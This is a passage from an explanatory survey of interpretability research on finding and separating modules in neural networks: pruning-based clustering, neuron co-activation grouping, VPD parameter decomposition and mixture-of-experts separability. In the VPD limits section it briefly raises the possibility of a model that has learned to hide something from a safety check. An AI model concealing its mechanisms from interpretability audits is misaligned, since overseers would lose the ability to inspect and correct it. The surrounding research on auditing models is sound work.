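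Their remedy is to prune the network before clustering its neurons. As in compression, the method alternates pruning with retraining, removing first neurons and then connections. When the network can no longer match its original accuracy, the method goes back and prunes in smaller steps. It then groups neurons in the same layer if they feed into the same later neurons. Finally, it merges groups in neighbouring layers if nearly all the links leaving the earlier group go to the later one and nearly all the links entering the later group come from the earlier one (at least 90% in both cases for logic functions).

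On four logic functions, the final version recovered the known structure in 99% of networks. That figure overstates how well the method works, because Patil and colleagues used the same four functions to choose its settings. Two other rules for deciding the number of groups succeeded only 49% of the time. On a task with real images, reading two handwritten digits side by side, the method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 networks.

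How well the method works depends heavily on the task and the training. It found fully separate sub-functions at every training setting that let the network learn the task. Sub-functions whose result is shared by several outputs were harder to find. In one set of networks with two hidden layers, the method recovered the shared sub-function in none of four networks at a learning rate of 0.005, one of four at 0.01, and all four at 0.05. Recovery was also less reliable when two sub-functions used some of the same inputs, and when the network had fewer layers than the function has levels. In a harder task, where three logic functions operated on two digits, the method usually found the three functions at the output. It found the two sub-functions that recognize the digits only in deeper networks, and it rarely grouped the neurons in the middle layers correctly.

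The method often recovered a structure that differed from the intended one but computed exactly the same function with a few extra links. The researchers counted these cases as errors, but a network that uses the alternative structure still computes the function correctly. A task can have several valid decompositions, so knowing the task is not enough to determine which one a network has learned. Because the method retrains the network as it prunes, it also can't show how the original network was organised.

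### Grouping by joint activity

The studies so far used small networks or image classifiers. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups language model neurons that are active on the same texts. The method starts from a table with one row per neuron and one column per text. Each entry records how strongly the neuron responds to the text, averaged over the text's tokens and measured in standard deviations from the neuron's usual level. The method then sorts the rows and columns into modules at the same time, so each module consists of some neurons and the texts that excite them. Every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module.

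The method looks for the division that maximises

score = average activation within modules × balance.

The first factor is higher when the neurons in each module respond strongly to that module's texts. Used alone, it would favour one huge module and several tiny ones. Balance is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two equal modules each have a size of 50 × 50 = 2,500, so the balance is 2,500. If one module has 99 neurons and 99 texts and the other has one of each, the balance is only about 2.

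The algorithm starts with a grouping from an ordinary clustering method. It then keeps the texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score. Next it does the same for the texts, and it repeats both steps until nothing moves. It can stop at a good division that is not the best one.

Yu and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used 8,400 texts, divided equally among seven human categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. The algorithm did not see the categories. The researchers then described each text by its average activation in every module and trained a simple classifier to predict the category from these averages. With 15 modules in the largest model, the classifier was right on 82% of new texts, compared with 14% for guessing. The best standard clustering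 method reached 79%, so most of the information doesn't depend on the new algorithm. The comparison did not include random groups of neurons, which might carry some of the same information.

To name the modules, the researchers gave another language model the texts that activated each one most and asked what they had in common. Programming, mathematics and writing appeared with 10, 15 and 20 modules, and larger numbers gave finer divisions, such as creative, formal and professional writing. Other modules cut across the human categories. In an example with five modules, three were distinguished by form or language rather than skill: one responded to instructions to adopt a role, another to short, direct requests, and a third to text in languages other than English, whether the text was a question, a translation request or something to complete.

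A list of texts that activate a module is also weak evidence for what the module does. Neurons can be active together without depending on each other, and Yu and colleagues don't report switching off a module to see which abilities got worse.

### Comparing groups with human skills

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, by Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), directly compares network modules with categories from psychology. Each module is an entire weight matrix, such as one of the four in a layer's attention mechanism, and is therefore much larger than a neuron. The researchers took 53 skills that psychologists sort into four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. They asked ChatGPT to list the skills needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. They then pruned three models from the Llama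 2 family separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each matrix survived.

Combining the two sets of results links skills to matrices. Two skills are strongly linked if they rely on the same matrices, and an algorithm used these links to sort the skills into communities. The researchers compared the communities with the four families using the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of skills that both groupings put together or both separate, and corrects for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The results lay between −0.05 and 0.08 for every model and amount of pruning, so the communities were essentially unrelated to the psychologists' families.

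The communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills, and Bhandari and colleagues tested whether this has practical value. They compared training only the community that best matched a dataset with training the same number of randomly chosen matrices, and with training all the matrices. Training all of them worked best, and training the matching community worked no better than training the random selection. But the random matrices were often the same type as those in the community and only a layer or two away, so they may have done similar work. Grouping whole matrices could also miss specialised neurons within them.

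Finer units may give a different answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much 46 tasks use the same neurons, and reports a modular pattern across four cognitive domains. Tasks might share neurons simply because their prompts use similar words, which is a problem for any study of joint activity. To check this, the researchers repeated the clustering with text similarity in place of neuron overlap, and tested whether the overlap predicts the domains beyond what similar wording explains. They conclude that the wording does not drive the pattern.

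Agreement with human categories can also depend on how fine the categories are. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) sorts prompts from four tasks (naming a recipient, continuing a sequence, tracking which items belong together, and arithmetic) without using task labels. In all three models tested, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. This is an easy test because the tasks are so different. Within a task, the clusters matched the researchers' own variants only some of the time. In GPT-2, prompts that mention two people and prompts that mention three fell into separate clusters, but different kinds of sequences often fell into the same cluster.

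## How can a network's weights be split into separate mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition writes each weight as a sum, so that a weight of 3 might consist of 1 from one mechanism and 2 from another. The aim is to find pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. Clustering and pruning cannot divide a single weight between mechanisms in this way, because clustering puts every neuron in exactly one group and a pruning mask keeps or deletes each weight whole.

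### Dividing a matrix between mechanisms

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. For example, a matrix that takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs 3a − b and 3b − a is the sum of two simpler matrices. One adds the inputs and sends the total, a + b, to both outputs. The other doubles the difference, a − b, then adds the result to the first output and subtracts it from the second. The difference matrix outputs zero when a and b are equal, and the sum matrix outputs zero when they are opposites, such as 5 and −5. All four weights in the original matrix contain a contribution from both simpler matrices, so deleting any one weight would damage both mechanisms.

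Each of these pieces is a rank-one matrix. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its read direction as the weights. It then multiplies a fixed pattern, its write direction, by that sum and adds the result to the outputs.

The same matrix can be split in infinitely many other ways. For example, each output could have its own piece, 3a − b and 3b − a. These pieces also have rank one and add up correctly, but both are needed whether the inputs are equal or opposite. The method therefore needs a criterion for choosing between splits, and the main one is that fewer pieces should be needed on each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but subtracting the piece that stores it from the weights should not change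 the output on unrelated text.

Their method, published in January 2025, was attribution-based parameter decomposition. Every piece took as much memory as the whole network, and gradients gave only a rough estimate of which pieces mattered, so the researchers tested it only on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) switched to rank-one pieces of single matrices and tested which were needed by removing them in random amounts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted this to transformers and decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one or two of the pieces made the model much less likely to name the right sport. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2026 version, adversarial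 parameter decomposition (VPD), to all the attention and neuron layers of a small language model.

### How VPD works

The method writes each of the original network's weight matrices as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder. Gradient descent adjusts the pieces while the original weights stay fixed. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms that use features in superposition.

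A second network learns to predict, from the original network's activations, how much each piece matters at each token. This score, called causal importance (g), ranges from 0, meaning that removing the piece should make no difference, to 1, meaning that the piece is needed. The second network's published dimensions imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model under study.

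The importance values set limits on a mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is any number from 0 to 1.

A piece with an importance of 1 stays fully on, a piece at 0.4 can have any strength from 0.4 to 1, and a piece at 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder always counts as unneeded. The program then runs the network with the masked pieces in place of the original weights and measures the KL divergence from the original predictions. It picks some values of r at random and finds others with an adversarial search for the values that do the most damage.

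Training minimises a weighted sum of five loss terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Divergence when r is random | Unneeded pieces are usually safe to remove |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Divergence when a search picks the most damaging r | Unneeded pieces are safe to remove in bad combinations too |
| Importance minimality | The total of the importance values | Few pieces are needed per token |
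| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are needed on many tokens | Each piece is simple |
| Remainder size | The squared size of the remainder | The pieces account for the original weights |

A rank-one piece can still do two unrelated jobs, for instance one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. The frequency term discourages this. Suppose such a piece is needed on 1,000 tokens, 500 for each job. Splitting it into two pieces leaves the total importance at 1,000, so the importance term doesn't favour the split. The frequency term multiplies each piece's count by the base-2 logarithm of one more than that count. This gives about 9,970 for the single piece and a total of 8,970 for the two specialised ones, so training favours the split.

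The researchers choose how much each term counts, as they do with the penalty in pruning. Importance minimality has to count enough to limit how many pieces are active at once, but not so much that it ruins the predictions.

### Why unneeded pieces must be removable in every combination

Suppose that two pieces contribute +3 and −3 to an output that is otherwise 10. The output is 10 when both are on or both are off, but 13 or 7 when only one is on. A test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces together would count both as unneeded, because their effects cancel. VPD has to count both as needed, because its masks can switch off either one alone.

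Random masks reveal this problem but make it look smaller than it can be. If a network had 100 such pairs, random strengths would typically shift the output by about 12, because most of the errors offset each other. Keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones would shift it by 300. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial term, a search could still find masks that made its predictions worse than chance.

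The same rule excludes decompositions that merely memorise. Imagine a network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, and 100 different training inputs. A useless decomposition could give each input its own piece with a weight of 2, then add a piece of −198 that is never needed, so that the pieces sum to 2. Each input needs only its own piece, which gives the right answer alone. But this decomposition is a lookup table with 100 entries, and it obscures that the network does the same thing every time. The rule excludes it because switching on a second input's piece makes the network multiply by 4. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general case, in which every training text gets a made-up piece that reproduces the right output and has nothing to do with how the network works.

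If the rule holds, explanations of single texts can be combined. The pieces needed for one text and those needed for another can be switched on together, and the network should still handle both texts correctly. Without this property, an overseer might learn nothing about one prediction from the explanation of another.

However, the rule is too strict if taken literally. In superposition, mechanisms that are not in use still add small errors, which normally offset each other. An unrestricted search could keep only the errors that point in one direction and make almost any decomposition fail. The researchers therefore make the search reuse its choices. During training, it carries them over from one batch of texts to the next, and in the final tests it must use a single set of choices for a whole batch of 128 texts. This makes the search more likely to find faults that affect many texts than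 chance errors that affect only one.

### Results on a small language model

The test model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of ordinary text. The researchers decomposed 24 matrices, leaving out the ones that convert tokens to and from activations. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, and training left about 10,000 that are needed at least occasionally. An average token needs 205 of these, or about 2%.

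Each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down, so the live pieces together take about as many numbers as the 28 million weights they describe. Describing what the network does at any one time takes fewer numbers, because only a few of the pieces are needed.

The next table gives the model's loss under different masks, without the remainder. The last column gives the share of the original training run that the model needed to reach the same loss.

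| What runs | Cross-entropy loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each piece at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each piece at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
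| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Running only the needed pieces raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after 12% of its training. The loss is lower when the unneeded pieces run at random strengths, averaging half on, so those pieces must still contribute something. The researchers point out that an earlier method did no better when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4. The corresponding figure there was 10%, although percentages from such different models are hard to compare.

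The researchers used intruder detection to check whether the pieces respond to coherent kinds of text. A language model is given several examples on which a piece is needed and one on which it is not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD pieces scored well above that when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, but much lower when they counted every value above zero. A high score shows that the examples belong together, but it doesn't provide a correct label for them.

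### Attention spread over several heads

An attention head weights the current token and earlier ones by comparing the current token's query with each token's key. Each of the model's attention layers has six heads, and VPD splits the query and key matrices for all six at once, so a piece can belong to several heads. In the second layer, none of the query or key pieces was confined to one head.

One head in that layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and a researcher who studied heads one by one might call it the previous-token head. VPD attributes the behaviour to one query piece and one key piece that work together in several heads. The two pieces are needed on 97% and 99.8% of tokens. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible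 difference.

Another query piece responds to "is", "was", "seems" and similar verbs. It works with two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there", so together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there was". The query piece also responds strongly to "she is", but no key piece matches, so it usually has no effect on the output and its importance there is low. The detection is crude, since a verb late in a text can direct attention to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

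Importance values can separate two mechanisms only if some inputs need one and not the other. A comment on the LessWrong post *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that the method would have difficulty if one layer had many circuits that were all in use on every token.

### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a separately trained substitute for a layer of neurons. It has many more units than the layer, but only a few are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four layers of neurons with transcoders and compared the result with VPD. VPD gave better predictions for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting them, when each method was trained in its usual way.

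This comparison favours VPD, which learns to reproduce the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce one layer at a time. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, some did better than VPD, with one set raising the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders had learned to work with clean inputs from the original model. When they received inputs containing errors from earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by roughly 3, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every set-up. Some of the transcoders' advantage evidently came from adapting to one test condition. In intruder detection, VPD pieces did about as well as transcoders with the usual training and better than those trained on the final output.

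Transcoders also tend to split one general feature into several narrow ones when given more units, so the number of features depends on how many units the researcher allowed. VPD's count, by contrast, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 live pieces, on a stricter definition of "live", when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original number.

The pieces can differ between runs even when their number is stable. The researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each piece to its closest counterpart. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, but only 0.28 for whole pieces. The write directions of conventionally trained transcoders scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally good decompositions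 instead of one correct set of mechanisms. If so, an auditor who runs the method twice could get two different but equally valid lists of parts.

### Tracing a prediction and editing the model

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. In one of two searches for the pieces behind this prediction, the researchers switched off everything else and found that six pieces were enough, and that these raised the probability to 90%. The six pieces form two readable paths. One carries information about gender from "princess" to the next token, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. But when the researchers set the remaining pieces to adversarially chosen strengths instead of switching them off, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%.

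A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 pieces, and the probability then fell only to 44% under attack. The six pieces can produce "her", but they can't suppress the other pathways that favour different words. The researchers suspect that much of the earlier work that used masks to find circuits has the same problem. They did not try to explain all 150 pieces.

They also edited the model by hand, without any training. They found a piece that is needed at the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and ";)" and is mostly inactive when the same characters appear elsewhere. When they changed its write direction to strongly favour the letter "o", the model began to turn emoticons into surprised faces, as they had predicted.

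For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to a weight matrix. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The researchers had also picked an unusually easy target, because few pieces seemed to be involved in emoticons. However, they found LoRA's training examples by looking for tokens where the emoticon piece was needed, so the decomposition helped both methods. Half of the researchers work at Goodfire, whose *Paper Summary* acknowledges that there is "still a performance gap".

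Knowing what a piece responds to may also help with fine-tuning. *Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results by training just the one piece whose description mentioned only German.

### Limits

The decomposition fails under a long enough adversarial search, which finds combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces that destroy the model's predictions when changed. The divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. For comparison, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence below 11, and according to Goodfire, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Some of this failure is acceptable because requiring full robustness would be too strict, but nobody knows how much robustness is enough. Bushnaq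 and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone would realistically make the harmful combination of changes while studying or editing the model. That may be reasonable for research, but it is less reassuring for a safety check on a model that might have learned to hide something.

The model is also tiny by current standards. *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but a later test by another group gives reason to doubt that. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to single matrices from three larger models. On Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, VPD's intruder score was 0.20, the same as guessing.

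Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.62. It ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations, so that the piece is on exactly when the feature is present. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's immediate output instead of the model's final predictions. Cao and colleagues argue that weights alone allow too many decompositions and that activations are needed to choose between them. But their method leaves out VPD's requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, so its pieces may be easier to read without being safe to combine. VPD is also sensitive to its settings, and a competing group's test on one matrix per model doesn't rule out that VPD can work at this scale.

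Researchers also lack a principled measure of how simple a piece is. VPD uses two substitutes, the rank-one form and the penalty on frequent use, but the researchers have no reason to think these are the best choices. A short list of weights can still take part in a complicated calculation, because the nonlinear functions between the matrices determine how the pieces interact.

Those interactions are missing from the team's circuit diagrams. The diagrams are attribution graphs, in which each link estimates how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular prompt. Unlike a computational graph, an attribution graph doesn't give the rule that turns one piece's output into the next piece's input, so it can't be run to get the answer. Its estimates can also be misleading. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in a query piece has almost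 no effect, so the estimated influence is close to zero, even though removing the piece completely might shift attention to other tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore describe their explanations of the model's behaviour as incomplete.

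## Can the discovered parts be run alone and recombined?

Someone who has found a part of a network may want to load it without the rest, replace it with a better version, or combine it with another part. This only works if the part is separable, and ordinary training does nothing to make parts separable. The best evidence that parts can be separable comes from mixture-of-experts models, which already run only some of their parts, called experts, at a time. In a standard model, a small group of experts usually fails without the others. In 2026, researchers changed the training so that groups that work alone formed without anyone having to decide what each group was for.

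### How a mixture of experts works

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the neurons in every layer. A mixture of experts replaces each layer of neurons with many smaller layers, called experts, and adds a router that determines which experts run for each token. The attention heads stay the same.

The router multiplies a token's activations by a small matrix to get one score per expert, then converts the scores into probabilities. Only the k experts with the highest probabilities run. The layer's output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by that expert's probability. For example, if four experts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and k is 2, the layer outputs 0.4 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.3 times the output of expert 2. Some designs also have a shared expert that runs for every token.

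This saves computation but not memory, because the next token could need any of the experts, so all of them have to be loaded.

Training a router has a well-known problem. An expert that the router never selects gets no training, so it doesn't improve, and the router continues to ignore it. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) describe these "dead experts" in *Branch-Train-MiX*. The usual remedy is load balancing, which adds a penalty for uneven use:

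penalty = n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here n is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that go to an expert, and P is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and one expert per token, perfectly even use gives a penalty of 1. Sending every token to the same expert with probability 1 gives a penalty of 4.

### Experts for domains that people chose

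The simplest way to get separable experts is to choose the domains first and train one expert for each. Sukhbaatar and colleagues made three copies of Llama-2 7B, an ordinary language model, and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then combined the neurons of the three copies and the original into a single model with four experts in each layer. They averaged the attention weights and trained the combined model on all the data so that the router could learn.

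The mathematics copy alone scored 39.5% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, compared with 14.7% for the original model. But its score on a trivia test was 37.1%, down from the original's 58.5%. The combined model was better than the original at mathematics, code and general knowledge, and no worse at common-sense reasoning.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for joint training, so organisations can contribute experts without sharing their data. Each data owner takes the same public model, adds one expert, and trains it alongside the model's own neurons, which stay frozen, as do the attention weights. Because every new expert is trained with the same frozen neurons, the experts also work with each other. A four-expert version averaged 46.7 across the tests, but only 38.8 when trained without the frozen neurons. Each owner also supplies one row of the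 router's matrix. The row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and stacking the rows gives the complete router.

The full FlexOlmo model had a public expert and seven specialised ones, and averaged 52.4 on 31 tests. The public model alone averaged 42.4, and the best specialised expert alone averaged 41.8. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

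Freezing all the shared weights works when an expert mainly has to learn new knowledge, but not when it has to change how the model behaves. *Train separately, merge together* (Allen Institute for AI, April 2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had no effect when the shared weights were frozen. The institute's newer method, BAR, lets each expert's training change some of the shared weights and then averages the resulting versions. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the combined model's code score by 16.5 points and left its scores in other domains essentially unchanged. Retraining the whole model still gave the best overall score, 50.5 against 49.1 for BAR.

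Such experts are named for their training data, but the combined model may use them differently. In the model of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, tokens from the mathematics test GSM8K went mostly to the code expert and the original Llama-2 expert, while tokens from a harder mathematics test went more often to the mathematics expert. Load balancing also changed the experts' roles. The code expert was unused without load balancing but became the most used expert for both code and mathematics when it was added.

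Choosing the domains in advance has other drawbacks. Somebody has to label the training data, and many texts don't clearly belong to one domain. Ai2's *EMO* (2026) adds that fixed domains fix the model's structure, so it isn't obvious which experts to use for a new kind of task.

### Letting the groups emerge

EMO, which Ai2 released in May 2026, uses document boundaries instead of domain labels. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) observe in *EMO* that the tokens in a document usually come from the same domain. During training, the router therefore selects experts for all of a document's tokens from one limited pool. The router's own probabilities determine which experts are in the pool, which can differ between documents.

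Suppose a layer has four experts, the pool size is two, and a document has just two tokens.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second token | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. If each token uses one expert, the first token gets expert 1, as it would have anyway. The second token would have used expert 4, which is not in the pool. That token's probabilities for experts 1 and 2 are rescaled from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6 so that they add up to 1, and it uses expert 2 instead.

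The rule isn't based on subject matter, but experts that share a pool train on the same documents, which presumably makes the router more likely to choose them together for similar documents later. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes a precedent, a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues that sent all the tokens in a text to the same expert. This encouraged experts to specialise in subject matter, whereas routing each token separately often led them to specialise in shallow features of syntax. EMO is less strict, because tokens can use different experts within the pool.

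If the pool is only as large as the number of experts each token uses, every token in the document gets the same experts, and if it includes all the experts, EMO is a standard model. Wang and colleagues first tried a fixed pool of 32 out of 128 experts. That model scored 36.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, using 32 experts but only 33.6% using all 128. They then chose a random pool size for each document, from eight experts to all of them. Scores rose to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128, and scores with smaller subsets also improved.

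Load balancing spreads tokens over all the experts, while the pool in this rule confines them to a few. Whether the two conflict depends on how many documents the load-balancing penalty covers. Suppose one document uses experts 1 and 2 equally and another uses experts 3 and 4 equally. The penalty is 1, its minimum, when calculated over both documents together, but 2 when calculated for each separately, which would push both documents to use all four experts. Many training programs calculate the penalty over only a few documents at a time, and this made EMO's training unstable. Wang and colleagues instead counted expert use across many documents.

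### How well a few experts work alone

The main experiment compared EMO with a standard mixture of experts that had the same architecture and the same 1 trillion tokens of training data. Both models have 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token.

To extract a part for a subject, Wang and colleagues ran the model on sample questions, averaged the router's probabilities and kept the highest-ranked experts in each layer. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average, while the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. Experts chosen at random soon did no better than guessing, so the selection matters. A more elaborate selection method helped the standard model when many experts remained, but the model's scores still fell sharply when fewer did.

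The researchers also applied the pool rule to a standard model for only the last 50 billion tokens of its training. The next table gives both models' scores on MMLU.

| Experts kept | EMO | Standard model with the pool rule added late |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

Adding the rule late gave some of the benefit, which suggests that existing models might not have to be retrained from scratch. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, because each question has four options. EMO scores 17.8 points above that with all its experts and 14.9 points above it with 16. With 16 experts, it therefore keeps about five-sixths of its advantage over guessing. This is a good result, but the loss is larger than the 3-point drop makes it seem.

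The full EMO model is also slightly worse than the standard one on most tests. It scored 63.1 to the standard model's 63.9 on nine multiple-choice tests, 57.9 to 59.7 on five tests that require written answers, 18.5 to 19.3 on a harder version of MMLU, and 12.0 to 13.9 on GSM8K. It was ahead only on MMLU, by 0.4 points. The deficits are small but probably real, because EMO was behind on the same four sets of tests in a shorter training run with 130 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matching.

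Extracted parts do worse on questions without a clear subject. In MMLU's "other" category, which covers miscellaneous topics, small subsets of EMO scored below models of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers left this category out of their averages because it is not a specific task. Leaving it out may raise the averages a little, but the low scores are also what one would expect if EMO's abilities are concentrated in different groups of experts.

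Even a successful subset doesn't run entirely alone, because it still needs the attention layers. Wang and colleagues did not divide those layers, which serve every subject.

### What the groups have in common

To see what EMO had learned to group together, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted them into 32 clusters by the similarity of their router probabilities. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote a short description of each cluster. EMO's clusters got descriptions such as "health, medical & wellness", "news reporting" and "US politics & elections", while the standard model's described types of word, such as prepositions and definite articles. Most tokens from a document fell into the same cluster in EMO but were spread across many in the standard model.

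Some of this follows from the training rule, which makes the tokens in a document share experts. But the rule doesn't make two different articles about health share a pool, so it alone doesn't explain the grouping by subject. One cluster contained the first token of every document, whatever the document's subject. The model has no context yet at that token.

The descriptions are weaker evidence than the clusters, because Wang and colleagues don't report testing whether someone could use the descriptions to predict which cluster a new text would fall into. In a separate check that doesn't depend on Claude Code's wording, they compared average expert use across 24 subject areas, using 20 million web documents that an earlier project had sorted by subject. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of use, most pairs of areas scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, with the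 clearest separation in the later layers. Expert use was also more similar between related subjects than between unrelated ones.

### Putting a part back

Running a part alone is easier than changing it and returning it to the network. Wang and colleagues extracted 32 experts from EMO, trained them further, and put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it still did worse than the 32 experts alone. The researchers call the test preliminary and don't explain the gap. Perhaps the router sometimes sent tokens to experts outside the retrained group.

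The EMO paper also doesn't report joining two extracted subsets of experts, such as one for law and one for biology, to see whether the result handles both subjects. Its evidence for recombination is therefore mostly that the full set of experts works well together, which is also how they were trained. Ai2 lists as open questions how to select and combine subsets, and how to update one without disturbing the full model.

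### Are standard models really inseparable?

Many experts can be removed from a standard mixture-of-experts model to make a smaller general model. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) notes that these models tolerate significant pruning and that how redundant the experts are depends on load balancing during training. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) removed half the experts from models with up to 122 billion parameters. Most earlier methods scored each expert separately, as if the effects of removing several added up. Accounting for interactions between experts gave better results, with gains of up to 6.1% on tests of the model as a coding agent.

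Removing redundant experts doesn't show that the remaining ones form separable groups. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether experts form such groups in Command A+, a standard model with 218 billion parameters. They used routing patterns to choose a group of 16 experts for each of six abilities, and fixed the groups and most of the criteria before testing. They then switched off each group and checked whether doing so harmed the matching ability at least three times as much as any other.

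Only the Arabic group passed the strictest test. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 and the loss on English, the worst side effect, by 0.43. Removing random groups of the same size typically raised the loss on Arabic by less than 0.64. The other groups failed, or passed only with certain texts or measures. Removing the Spanish group seemed to affect mainly Spanish on one collection of texts, but on another it also harmed performance on Arabic. The method did recover a known separation between languages and tasks in another model, so it can detect modules when they exist.

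Whole experts may be the wrong units to separate in standard models. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied six models and selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each of several kinds of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while different kinds shared 15 to 24%. Many of the neurons were in experts that also served other kinds of text. Keeping or removing a whole expert would therefore affect several kinds of text, which could explain why small subsets of standard models work so badly.

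### Combining circuits

Engineers design each expert as a unit, even if training determines which experts work together. Circuits found by pruning have no designed boundaries, so combining them tests separability in a different way. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a small transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, then used mask learning and mean ablation to find a circuit for each operation.

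Masks make circuits easy to combine. If one circuit keeps the first two of four neurons and another keeps the second and third, their intersection is the second neuron and their union is the first three. Mondorf and colleagues measured how much two circuits overlap by dividing the size of their intersection by the size of their union. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its end symbols and moving its first symbol to the end each kept about 16% of the activations. The overlap between pairs of these circuits was 0.36 to 0.42, whereas random selections of the same size would give about 0.09.

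They then ran unions as new circuits. On the string A B C, the "repeat" operation gives A B C A B C, "reverse" gives C B A, and "echo" gives A B C C. The next table shows how often each circuit gave exactly the right answer.

| Task | Repeat circuit | Reverse circuit | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Repeat | 86% | 0% | 69% |
| Reverse | 12% | 96% | 10% |

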